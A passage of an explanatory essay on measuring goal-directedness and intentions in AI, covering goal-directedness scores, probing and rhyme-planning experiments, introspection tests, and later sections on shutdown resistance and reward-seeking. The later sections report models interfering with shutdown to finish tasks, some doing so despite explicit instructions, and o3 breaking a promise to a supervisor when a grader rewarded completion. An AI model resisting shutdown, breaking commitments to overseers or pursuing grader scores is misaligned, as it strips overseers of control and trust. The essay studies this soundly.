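4. Compare those predictions with the predictions of a model that treats every move as equally likely.

For a single choice, the second step gives this formula:

P(move) = exp(β × expected value of the move) / sum of exp(β × expected value) over all the possible moves

The number β represents competence. At zero the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to choose the best move. The score is then:

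goal-directedness = average of [log₂ P(the move it makes) − log₂(1 / number of possible moves)], using the best-fitting β

The best fit for this mouse is a β of about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. The average of the first logarithm is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. With two equally likely moves, the second logarithm is −1. The score is therefore −0.72 − (−1), or 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 into 0.19 and 1 into 0.69.)

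| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

The score represents evidence, which adds up over repeated choices. If the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times out of ten, that sequence is about seven times as probable under the best-fitting model as under coin-tossing.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always seeks it, because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for avoidance if a researcher wants to distinguish the two. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A mouse scores zero for any outcome it can't affect.

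If nobody knows the goal, an algorithm can search through possible goals and keep the highest score it finds. The paper tests this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. When the target was a single square, a program that played perfectly scored 37.8 for reaching it, in natural-log units. When the target was four squares long, the score fell to 18.9, because more routes led to success and so reaching the target was weaker evidence of trying. But when the algorithm had to find the goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the target was, because the program kept heading for the nearest target squares, which the algorithm could identify as a narrower goal.

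The measure also has limitations, most of which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, so researchers have to measure goals in terms of something other than the system's own actions. For a language model, the text it writes would be a poor choice. The score may also be misleadingly low if researchers don't measure the outcome the system is pursuing. A thermostat with two settings that always switches correctly for the room's temperature would get a full bit, just like the perfect mouse. The score shows how well a goal predicts behaviour, but not whether a simple rule would predict it equally well, which Bennett's unity condition and Orseau's comparison with devices were meant to check.

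### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse that often misses the cheese may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott's measure gives it a low score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate willingness from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

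goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

With made-up numbers, suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 14 cm high on average, that a model's abilities should get it to 17 cm, and that it actually reaches 16 cm. Its score is 2/3. A clumsier model scores 1 if its abilities should get it to only 15 cm and it reaches that height.

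In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from a set of blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers while random events disrupted their actions and Wikipedia passages distracted them.

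The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model clearly used its full ability on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build.

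Everitt and colleagues found that the drop was not explained by models doing worse as their text grew longer. Models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Neither instruction gave it new abilities, so this is reasonable evidence that its performance was not limited by ability alone.

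"Unwilling" may still be the wrong word. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a habit of brevity would lead a model to take fewer measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that weighs its goal against saving energy, but a habit needn't involve weighing anything. The test also assumes that a model is more likely to do its best on a small task than a large one. All eight models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, although the method could be used on those too.

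### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model on a task like the mouse's. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to go to the goal one step at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times, and the researchers compared every move with the best available one.

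The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a preference for moving in certain directions. It succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An observer who didn't know its instructions might have concluded from this behaviour that it wanted keys. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from games to associate keys with progress.

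To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers then trained *probes*, small networks that take the model's internal activity as input and predict what is in each square. The best kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually put the goal and the model's position in roughly the right area, but it often marked several neighbouring squares. The researchers could then use this decoded map to check whether a mistaken move would have made sense if the map had been accurate.

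On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is a good idea, similar to explaining a person's mistake by a false belief. But some matches would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, since on average about 87% of the moves were the best ones on the real grid. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect the opposite.

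The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses this map. When they altered the internal activity at single layers, in the places where the probes had read it, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. A probe can find information that plays no part in producing an action. It would be stronger evidence to find a plan inside a model and change the model's actions by changing that plan.

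### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with several variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so MacDermott's measure gives a score of zero both to a mouse searching hard for cheese and to one wandering at random. This is a limitation, but a researcher can get round it by putting some cheese in the grid and watching what each mouse does. A score of zero means that this experiment provides no evidence of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show goal-directedness is absent.

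The problem of *granularity* is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything that will satisfy its hunger, or cheese now and not later. Each of these goals would produce the same run. Experiments can separate some of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a meal of grain, for instance, it probably wanted food in general. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment can identify a goal completely. The same is true of people, but we can often establish that someone wanted a drink without knowing whether they wanted a particular brand.

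When there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has lost the scent. The diagrams now contain loops, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for anyone studying groups of AI agents, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to calculate, as next month's weather is.

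Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid these difficulties, because different systems can have the same goal for different internal reasons. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese specifically.

To support this part of their case, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They then trained a second set of classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that determine its output. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals can't be distinguished from the weights.

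The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. These networks sorted points and never acted on anything, so it is a stretch to say that they had goals. Their weights also completely determine what they do, so a researcher could test each network on points from both tasks and see which it sorted better. If it sorted both equally well, its weights might not favour either task. The result does show that simple classifiers can fail to identify a network's task from its raw weights, which is a useful warning to anyone hoping to identify a goal that way. But Arghal's probes used the activity of a single network while it worked, and they found roughly where the goal square was.

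Measures of goal-directedness don't always detect it. Orseau's method classified the circling triangle as a device, and MacDermott's gives a random mouse zero. These results contradict Rajcic and Søgaard's further claim that if we look for intentional behaviour, "we will of course find instances of it". Once researchers agree on the possible goals, the outcomes to measure and the situations to test, they will get the same answer for the same mouse. Similarly, a train has a speed only relative to something, but its speed relative to the track is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does refute the idea that every system has a single amount of goal-directedness, whatever question we ask about it. They accept that the measures can be useful, though they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents.

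### Beliefs that fit any behaviour

A mathematical result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how much the answers depend on the choice of possible goals and beliefs. It concerns a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist may attribute to the system any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, however false. An attribution is acceptable if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of reaching the goal in a world where those beliefs were true.

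They prove that every system has at least one acceptable attribution. Some are trivial. If a mouse believes that it is equally likely to get the cheese whatever it does, every action is equally good. They also prove that for any system whose behaviour is not random, there is a goal and a set of beliefs that make its actual behaviour the *only* best choice. For example, we can say that a mouse that runs in circles for ever wants cheese and believes that one step off the circle would remove any chance of getting it. The same method works for any fixed behaviour, and it generalises Bennett's problem about the animal that climbs a tree.

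It doesn't work for random behaviour. Suppose a mouse could do no better than going left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. Then always going left and always going right must be equally good, since otherwise the mouse could improve its chances by always going the better way. So no goal can make the mixture the only best choice, unless the mouse has some limitation, such as a poor memory. MacDermott's measure can still give this mouse a score because it allows for an agent that pursues its goal imperfectly.

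The beliefs a theorist attributes can also change sensibly as the system gets new information, though some of them may lack evidence. Suppose a mouse wants to get cheese at least once and can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case any more cheese is on the left. Otherwise the cheese is on the right. The mouse should go right, because its choice matters only if it has had no cheese yet. A theorist can therefore describe it as certain that it has had none, though it has no evidence of that. McGregor and colleagues show that attributed beliefs can follow the ordinary rules for learning from evidence if they also include the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded, although this can fail for systems with limited memory.

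The theorem shows that any behaviour can be justified by some goal and some beliefs, so finding such a justification isn't enough to identify an agent. Orseau's method avoids this problem by allowing only four goals and assuming that the agent knows the maze, and MacDermott's does so by specifying which outcomes count. The theorem doesn't show that all attributions are equally good, but McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet identify which are more natural or useful, or which systems we understand better by attributing beliefs to them. The framework also ignores the form a belief takes. It treats believing that a jar holds seven biscuits as the same as believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although someone can believe the first without ever having thought of the second.

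A theorist must know everything the circling mouse will do before they can write down its strange belief, much as Dennett already knew the lectern would stay where it was. But if a mouse really is after the cheese, a researcher who has watched a few runs can predict which way it will turn in a maze it has never seen.

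## A planned rhyme and a disowned word: evidence from inside language models

People can predict which way a mouse will turn without knowing what happens inside it. With a language model, researchers can also record and alter each step of the computation, so they can look for an internal state that works like an intention, change it, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### One word at a time

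*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how language models write. A program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers, passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the final list for the last token to assign a probability to every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should be likely and "banana" unlikely. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

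This seems to rule out planning, because each run produces one token and the first stage of training rewards only good predictions of the next token. A model could write the second line of a couplet by choosing each word to fit the words before it, and look for a rhyme only at the end.

But the aim of a system's training doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and that people came to track the truth as a by-product. Likewise, predicting the next word well can require looking further ahead. When a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", the right choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether "accountant" will follow. A plan could also last beyond a single run, because the model can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens.

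### A rabbit before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised.

To see what the model was doing, researchers trained a second network to imitate part of it using 30 million *features*, units that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

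The "rabbit" features might not have caused the model to end the line with "rabbit". The words "grab it" could have activated those features at the line break and separately led the model to write the word. To test this, the researchers altered the features in the original model and left the first line unchanged. If the features were only a side effect of reading "grab it", altering them should not have changed the ending.

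When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" instead, and it changed the words leading up to the ending. The "rabbit" features had been promoting the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit but doesn't lead naturally to "habit". When the researchers suppressed both words and inserted "green", the ending changed only if they did so at the line-break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

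Suppressing a word shows that the model was relying on a state it had produced itself. An inserted state, by contrast, may be so strong or unnatural that it works by a route the model never normally uses. With the word suppressed, the model still produced a rhyme, as we would expect if it was trying to rhyme, though "habit" was already active and may simply have been the next strongest candidate.

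Inserting a word could make the model lose the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", it had originally ended the second line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. A person who wanted to write a couplet and found herself heading for "green" would probably reconsider.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tool missed some of the plans. They estimate that the tool gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they describe are cases where it worked.

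### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how misleading the correlation alone can be. They trained probes on models from three open families, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity a word or more into the second line.

The researchers then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers altered the state at the last word of the first line, so they apparently refer back to that word when producing a rhyme. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with results ranging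 from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other two models is very clear. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break. A similar doubt applies to the grid maps decoded in an earlier study of goal-directedness.

Changing the final word isn't enough to show planning either. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (*forward planning*), and it must cause the model to lead up to that word or idea with suitable words (*backward planning*). They note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although writing this sequence takes no planning.

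The study tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest one planned on a small scale. Suppressing its "accountant" features made it less likely to write "an", mostly through the effect on other features that choose the article. In couplets, changing the features for the rhyming sound changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it led to the new rhyme no better than the original words had. These models seem to settle on a sound early but generate most of the words before the rhyme without planning for it.

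Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *What's the plan?*, they report planning in all 23 open models they tested, some with only a billion parameters. In one example, steering a Gemma model towards words like "light" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took couplets that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the models to fill in the missing word. The models restored the original rhyming sound more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to it.

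That is fair evidence of preparation. But steering often worked best at the last word of the first line, where the rhyming sound appears. A change there may alter the model's representation of that word rather than a plan, as if someone had misheard "sick" as "light". The strongest evidence of a separate plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, in which steering at the line break was enough to change how the second line ended.

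### Did you mean to say "bread"?

A planned word can affect what a model writes without the model being able to tell that it planned it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, tested whether Claude models can distinguish words they meant to say from words that someone else put in their answers:

1. The model reads a sentence and gets a request for the word that comes to mind.
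2. The experimenter fills in the answer with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually says it was an accident.
4. In other trials, the experimenter adds the pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence, before the answer. The written text stays the same, but the model now more often says that it meant to say "bread".

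Lindsey ran this experiment with 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Neither adding the pattern for an unrelated word nor adding the "bread" pattern only after the answer, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant to say the word, had the same effect. So the reply depended on which pattern was added and when.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it less often. It appeared only when Lindsey altered layers slightly past the middle of the model.

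A model could answer the question in step 3 by rereading the sentence and working out whether "bread" was a likely response. Since the text didn't change, the experiment shows that the model also uses something it computed earlier. Lindsey calls this the model's prior "intention". The name has some basis, because the inserted patterns came from activity recorded when the model was about to talk about the word. But the pattern may only have made bread seem relevant. A person who smelled baking while she read the sentence might accept "bread" as her own answer, whether or not she had been about to say it.

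After accepting the word, the model made up a reason for having thought of it. In one trial it called its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. People also claim actions that someone else has forced on them, as Wegner's mouse experiment showed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, but it had estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately. A model's claim that it meant to say something can therefore depend on the relevant state even if its explanation is invented.

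### Replications and doubts

These abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey told the models that someone might insert a "thought" into their processing, and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time. The ordinary versions of the models almost never reported a thought when none had been inserted.

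Most of the criticism from 2026 concerns this second test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated it in large open models and found that the models could detect that something was odd even when they couldn't reliably identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect insertions, but asks whether they represent their own states or are just sensitive to irregularities and report them. It also cites a model that, after special training, detected 95.5% of insertions with no false alarms, and warns that such training may create a new mechanism for the task.

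The first criticism is less damaging to the experiment with "bread", because a pattern for some other word didn't work, which shows that the content mattered. The second is harder to answer. "Bread" is out of place as a response to an unrelated sentence, and adding the pattern may just make it less so. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, a circuit that checks whether the output fits the model's earlier activity. Such a circuit could help detect words that users put into a model's answers, and it needn't involve any general awareness of what the model intends.

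G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, moved closer to natural conditions by using Llama-3.1-70B's own stored activity. They gave the model open-ended requests, such as to think of a food, and found that it selected a topic before writing its first word. They then started some of its answers for it, for example with "Haggis is", and asked the model whether someone else had written the opening. It reliably detected these openings in five of the eight subjects they tried, even though the request alone doesn't show that "haggis" came from someone else, since any food is a suitable answer.

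Next they replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it had stored while reading "Describe haggis". In those five subjects, the probability that it would report interference had been between 56% and 99%, but it fell below 1% in four and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a mismatched replacement could also make it wrongly report interference in all eight subjects. The replacement worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report whether there was interference.

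This extends the result to another company's model, though Lindsey worked on both studies. But unlike the "bread" experiment, the replacement changes everything the model stored about the request, including what the request was. The model may then simply be comparing an answer about haggis with what now looks like a question about haggis, and its earlier choice of topic may not matter.

### From an active concept to an intention

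An intention is an attitude towards a whole thought, such as "I will end this line with 'rabbit'", so finding a concept inside a model isn't the same as finding an intention. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete thought, such as "There will be a war", isn't enough, because the model could expect it, want it, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

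The features in these experiments don't have that structure. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings of it, so if it amounts to a plan at the line break, that must be because of what it does there. Chalmers describes two common ways of deciding what an internal state is about, one based on what the state carries information about and the other on how the system uses it. Probes mostly test information, and interventions test use. Use seems more important for an intention, because a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit" could carry the same information as an intention to end it that way.

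Prediction and planning are unusually close in a language model, because the model's prediction of the next word also determines that word. A state can begin as a forecast of how a couplet will probably go and end up making it go that way. People's predictions about themselves don't usually work like this; someone who expects to sneeze doesn't take steps to make it happen. The change from "like" to words that lead to "habit" is more important than the change in the final word, because it shows that the state affects the steps leading to an outcome.

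Herrmann and Levinstein offer more detailed standards, though they wrote them for beliefs. The last column below suggests how they might apply to intentions.

| Standard | What it requires of a belief | A counterpart for an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | The model usually does what the state represents, unless something prevents it |
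| Coherence | It fits the model's other beliefs and survives rewording | It fits the model's other aims |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state works across subjects | The same kind of state marks plans in verse, prose and other tasks |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write | It shapes the steps as well as the outcome |

They want all four because a state can easily meet one by accident. Earlier researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect, with over 80% accuracy, whether a model believed a sentence. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't belief.

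The planned rhyme does well on use and reasonably well on accuracy. It does worse on coherence, since the model followed an inserted "green" even though this broke the rhyme. But it may be unfair to expect a model to resist a state that someone has forced on it. The planned rhyme does worst on uniformity. Hanna and Ameisen found that models plan differently for "an accountant" than for a couplet, and may plan in one case but not the other. Lindsey likewise found that different tests of self-report depend on different layers. So there may be many small mechanisms for preparing particular kinds of text, rather than a general state of intending.

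### Is the circuit the intention?

On one reading, these mechanisms make up a simple intention. The "rabbit" state forms before the line begins and leads to the words that prepare for the rhyme. When researchers remove that state, the model uses a different rhyme. If a state counts as an intention because of its causes and effects, as Kim holds, then an intention requires nothing more, and the exclusion argument poses no problem.

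The other reading is that "intention" adds nothing. Someone who knows the features, their connections and the text so far can predict the model's output more precisely than someone who knows only that the model intends to end on "rabbit".

Chalmers gives three replies to this objection: a full computational account may be too complicated for people to understand, it doesn't explain why the system acted, and it may miss generalisations. He thinks both kinds of explanation can be useful. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also proposes a broader category of attitudes that a system can have without a mind. But a thermostat has goals in this broader sense, so the "rabbit" state can belong to the category without being much like a person's intention.

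His first two replies are not very persuasive for a single couplet. The circuit is easy to follow once researchers have labelled its features, and the labels explain why the model wrote "like". But those labels aren't purely mechanistic. Calling a feature "rabbit" says what it is about, and without such labels the account would be an enormous list of multiplications. So even the sceptic's explanation relies on intentionality in the philosophical sense. The remaining dispute is whether we also need to say that the model *meant* to write "rabbit".

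The third reply depends on how much else the state explains. Suppose researchers asked the model at the line break what its last word would be, and its answer was "rabbit". Suppose it also avoided the word when the user ruled it out, and still ended on it, with different wording, when someone changed the middle of the line. If one state produced all three results, the model would come much closer to meeting Bennett's unity condition, and it would be useful to say that it intends to end on "rabbit". If the state only makes "like" and "rabbit" more likely in one couplet, we can say that without mentioning an intention.

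## Shutdown and reward: changing what a model is told or believes

The "rabbit" state explains at most one line of verse, whereas a motive such as wanting to stay switched on should affect what a model does in many situations. Researchers can test for such a motive without looking inside the model, by changing its instructions or beliefs and checking whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model had that motive. Devaluation experiments similarly change how much a rat wants its food.

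### Models that interfered with being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new problem themselves. Partway through, they received a warning that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

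When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Adding that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Palisade's models may have resisted shutdown because they had an unfinished task, rather than a will to survive. As Thorstad points out, they had no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work a user had given them. In a different experiment, researchers told a chatbot that they were going to replace it. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's conclusion that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down."

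### Clarifying the instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test to find out whether the models were preserving themselves or struggling with conflicting instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
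| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't necessarily interfere in the other 93%. This measure was stricter than Palisade's and counted any response except compliance as a failure, even handing in the answers early. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

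The models gave way when the instructions were clarified, but a model that wanted to stay on might also obey a clear instruction. The last version is more informative, because a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist after finishing its task, and none did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda still accept that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, which this test is too noisy to measure.

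Gemini's written reasoning also fits the simpler explanation. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In a third of the failures in the original version, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

### What Palisade disputed

Palisade largely agreed about the motive. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's researchers thought a drive to complete the task was more likely than a will to survive, and one of them later said they had never claimed otherwise. They disagreed about how much the clarified instructions had explained. Their own clarifications had not eliminated resistance in every model, and ambiguity does not easily explain Grok 4's 67% resistance rate, since the instruction had explicitly covered the conflict between shutdown and its task.

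When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that behaviour so sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a survival goal. Palisade replied that, with so many possible prompts, someone can always find one that removes a particular behaviour, and that finding it doesn't explain the behaviour. How hard researchers searched for the behaviour also matters, and Palisade's team said it had appeared in roughly the second set-up they tried. These points are compatible. The clarified instructions show what the resistance depended on in this test, but not that it would disappear in others.

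People also disagree about whether a drive to complete tasks is reassuring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-preservation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue it. On this view, the models behaved as the theory predicts. Thorstad replied that an agent may also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respecting people's wishes. Nanda replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is easier to control than one that keeps its own goal across tasks, because developers can instruct it to put shutdown first.

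The interference could be intentional even if the models didn't value survival as an end. Like the coffee-fetching robot that Ward and colleagues described, a model can intend to resist shutdown as a means to finishing its task. When the shutdown came after the task, the models didn't need to resist in order to finish, and the resistance disappeared. This is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, and it is evidence that the models had been resisting in order to finish.

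### Shutdown requests in 2026

Newer models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and had seven recent models continue them. The models could check a digital signature to verify a request. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%. Four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks.

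When the researchers provided no signature to check, Qwen's rate on the harder benchmark was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 23.0%, up from zero with one. In another test, they planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about forged instructions, which neither side had tested in 2025.

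But doubt about the request can't explain every case. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these conversations, the model wrote that the task took priority. Biyani and colleagues warn that these stated reasons don't establish the models' motives.

The wording of the requests also provides some evidence. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three settings, as we would expect if models resist in order to finish the task. However, that message didn't mention shutting the model down, so a model that wanted to survive would have had no reason to resist it either. In the developers' conversations, a request just to stop working produced the most failures, but on the harder benchmark an order to terminate the model did.

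### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a language model's rewards usually come from an automated *grader*, which scores what the model produces. The model may learn to pursue high scores from the grader instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell from that behaviour which aim the model has, as in CoinRun before researchers moved the coin.

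Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing the model's beliefs. They didn't just put the new information in a prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or realise that it was in a test. Their method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of memos, articles and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
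2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses the first style.
4. Calculate the difference:

gap = rate when the grader wants the style and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better for the task.

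The test requires a conflict between authorities. In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model might do what the grader wants because it assumes that users want the same. It can't assume this if it has learned that users want the opposite.

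### Which authority o3 followed

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither adequately explained the change.

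In a more serious test than the one with quotation marks, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
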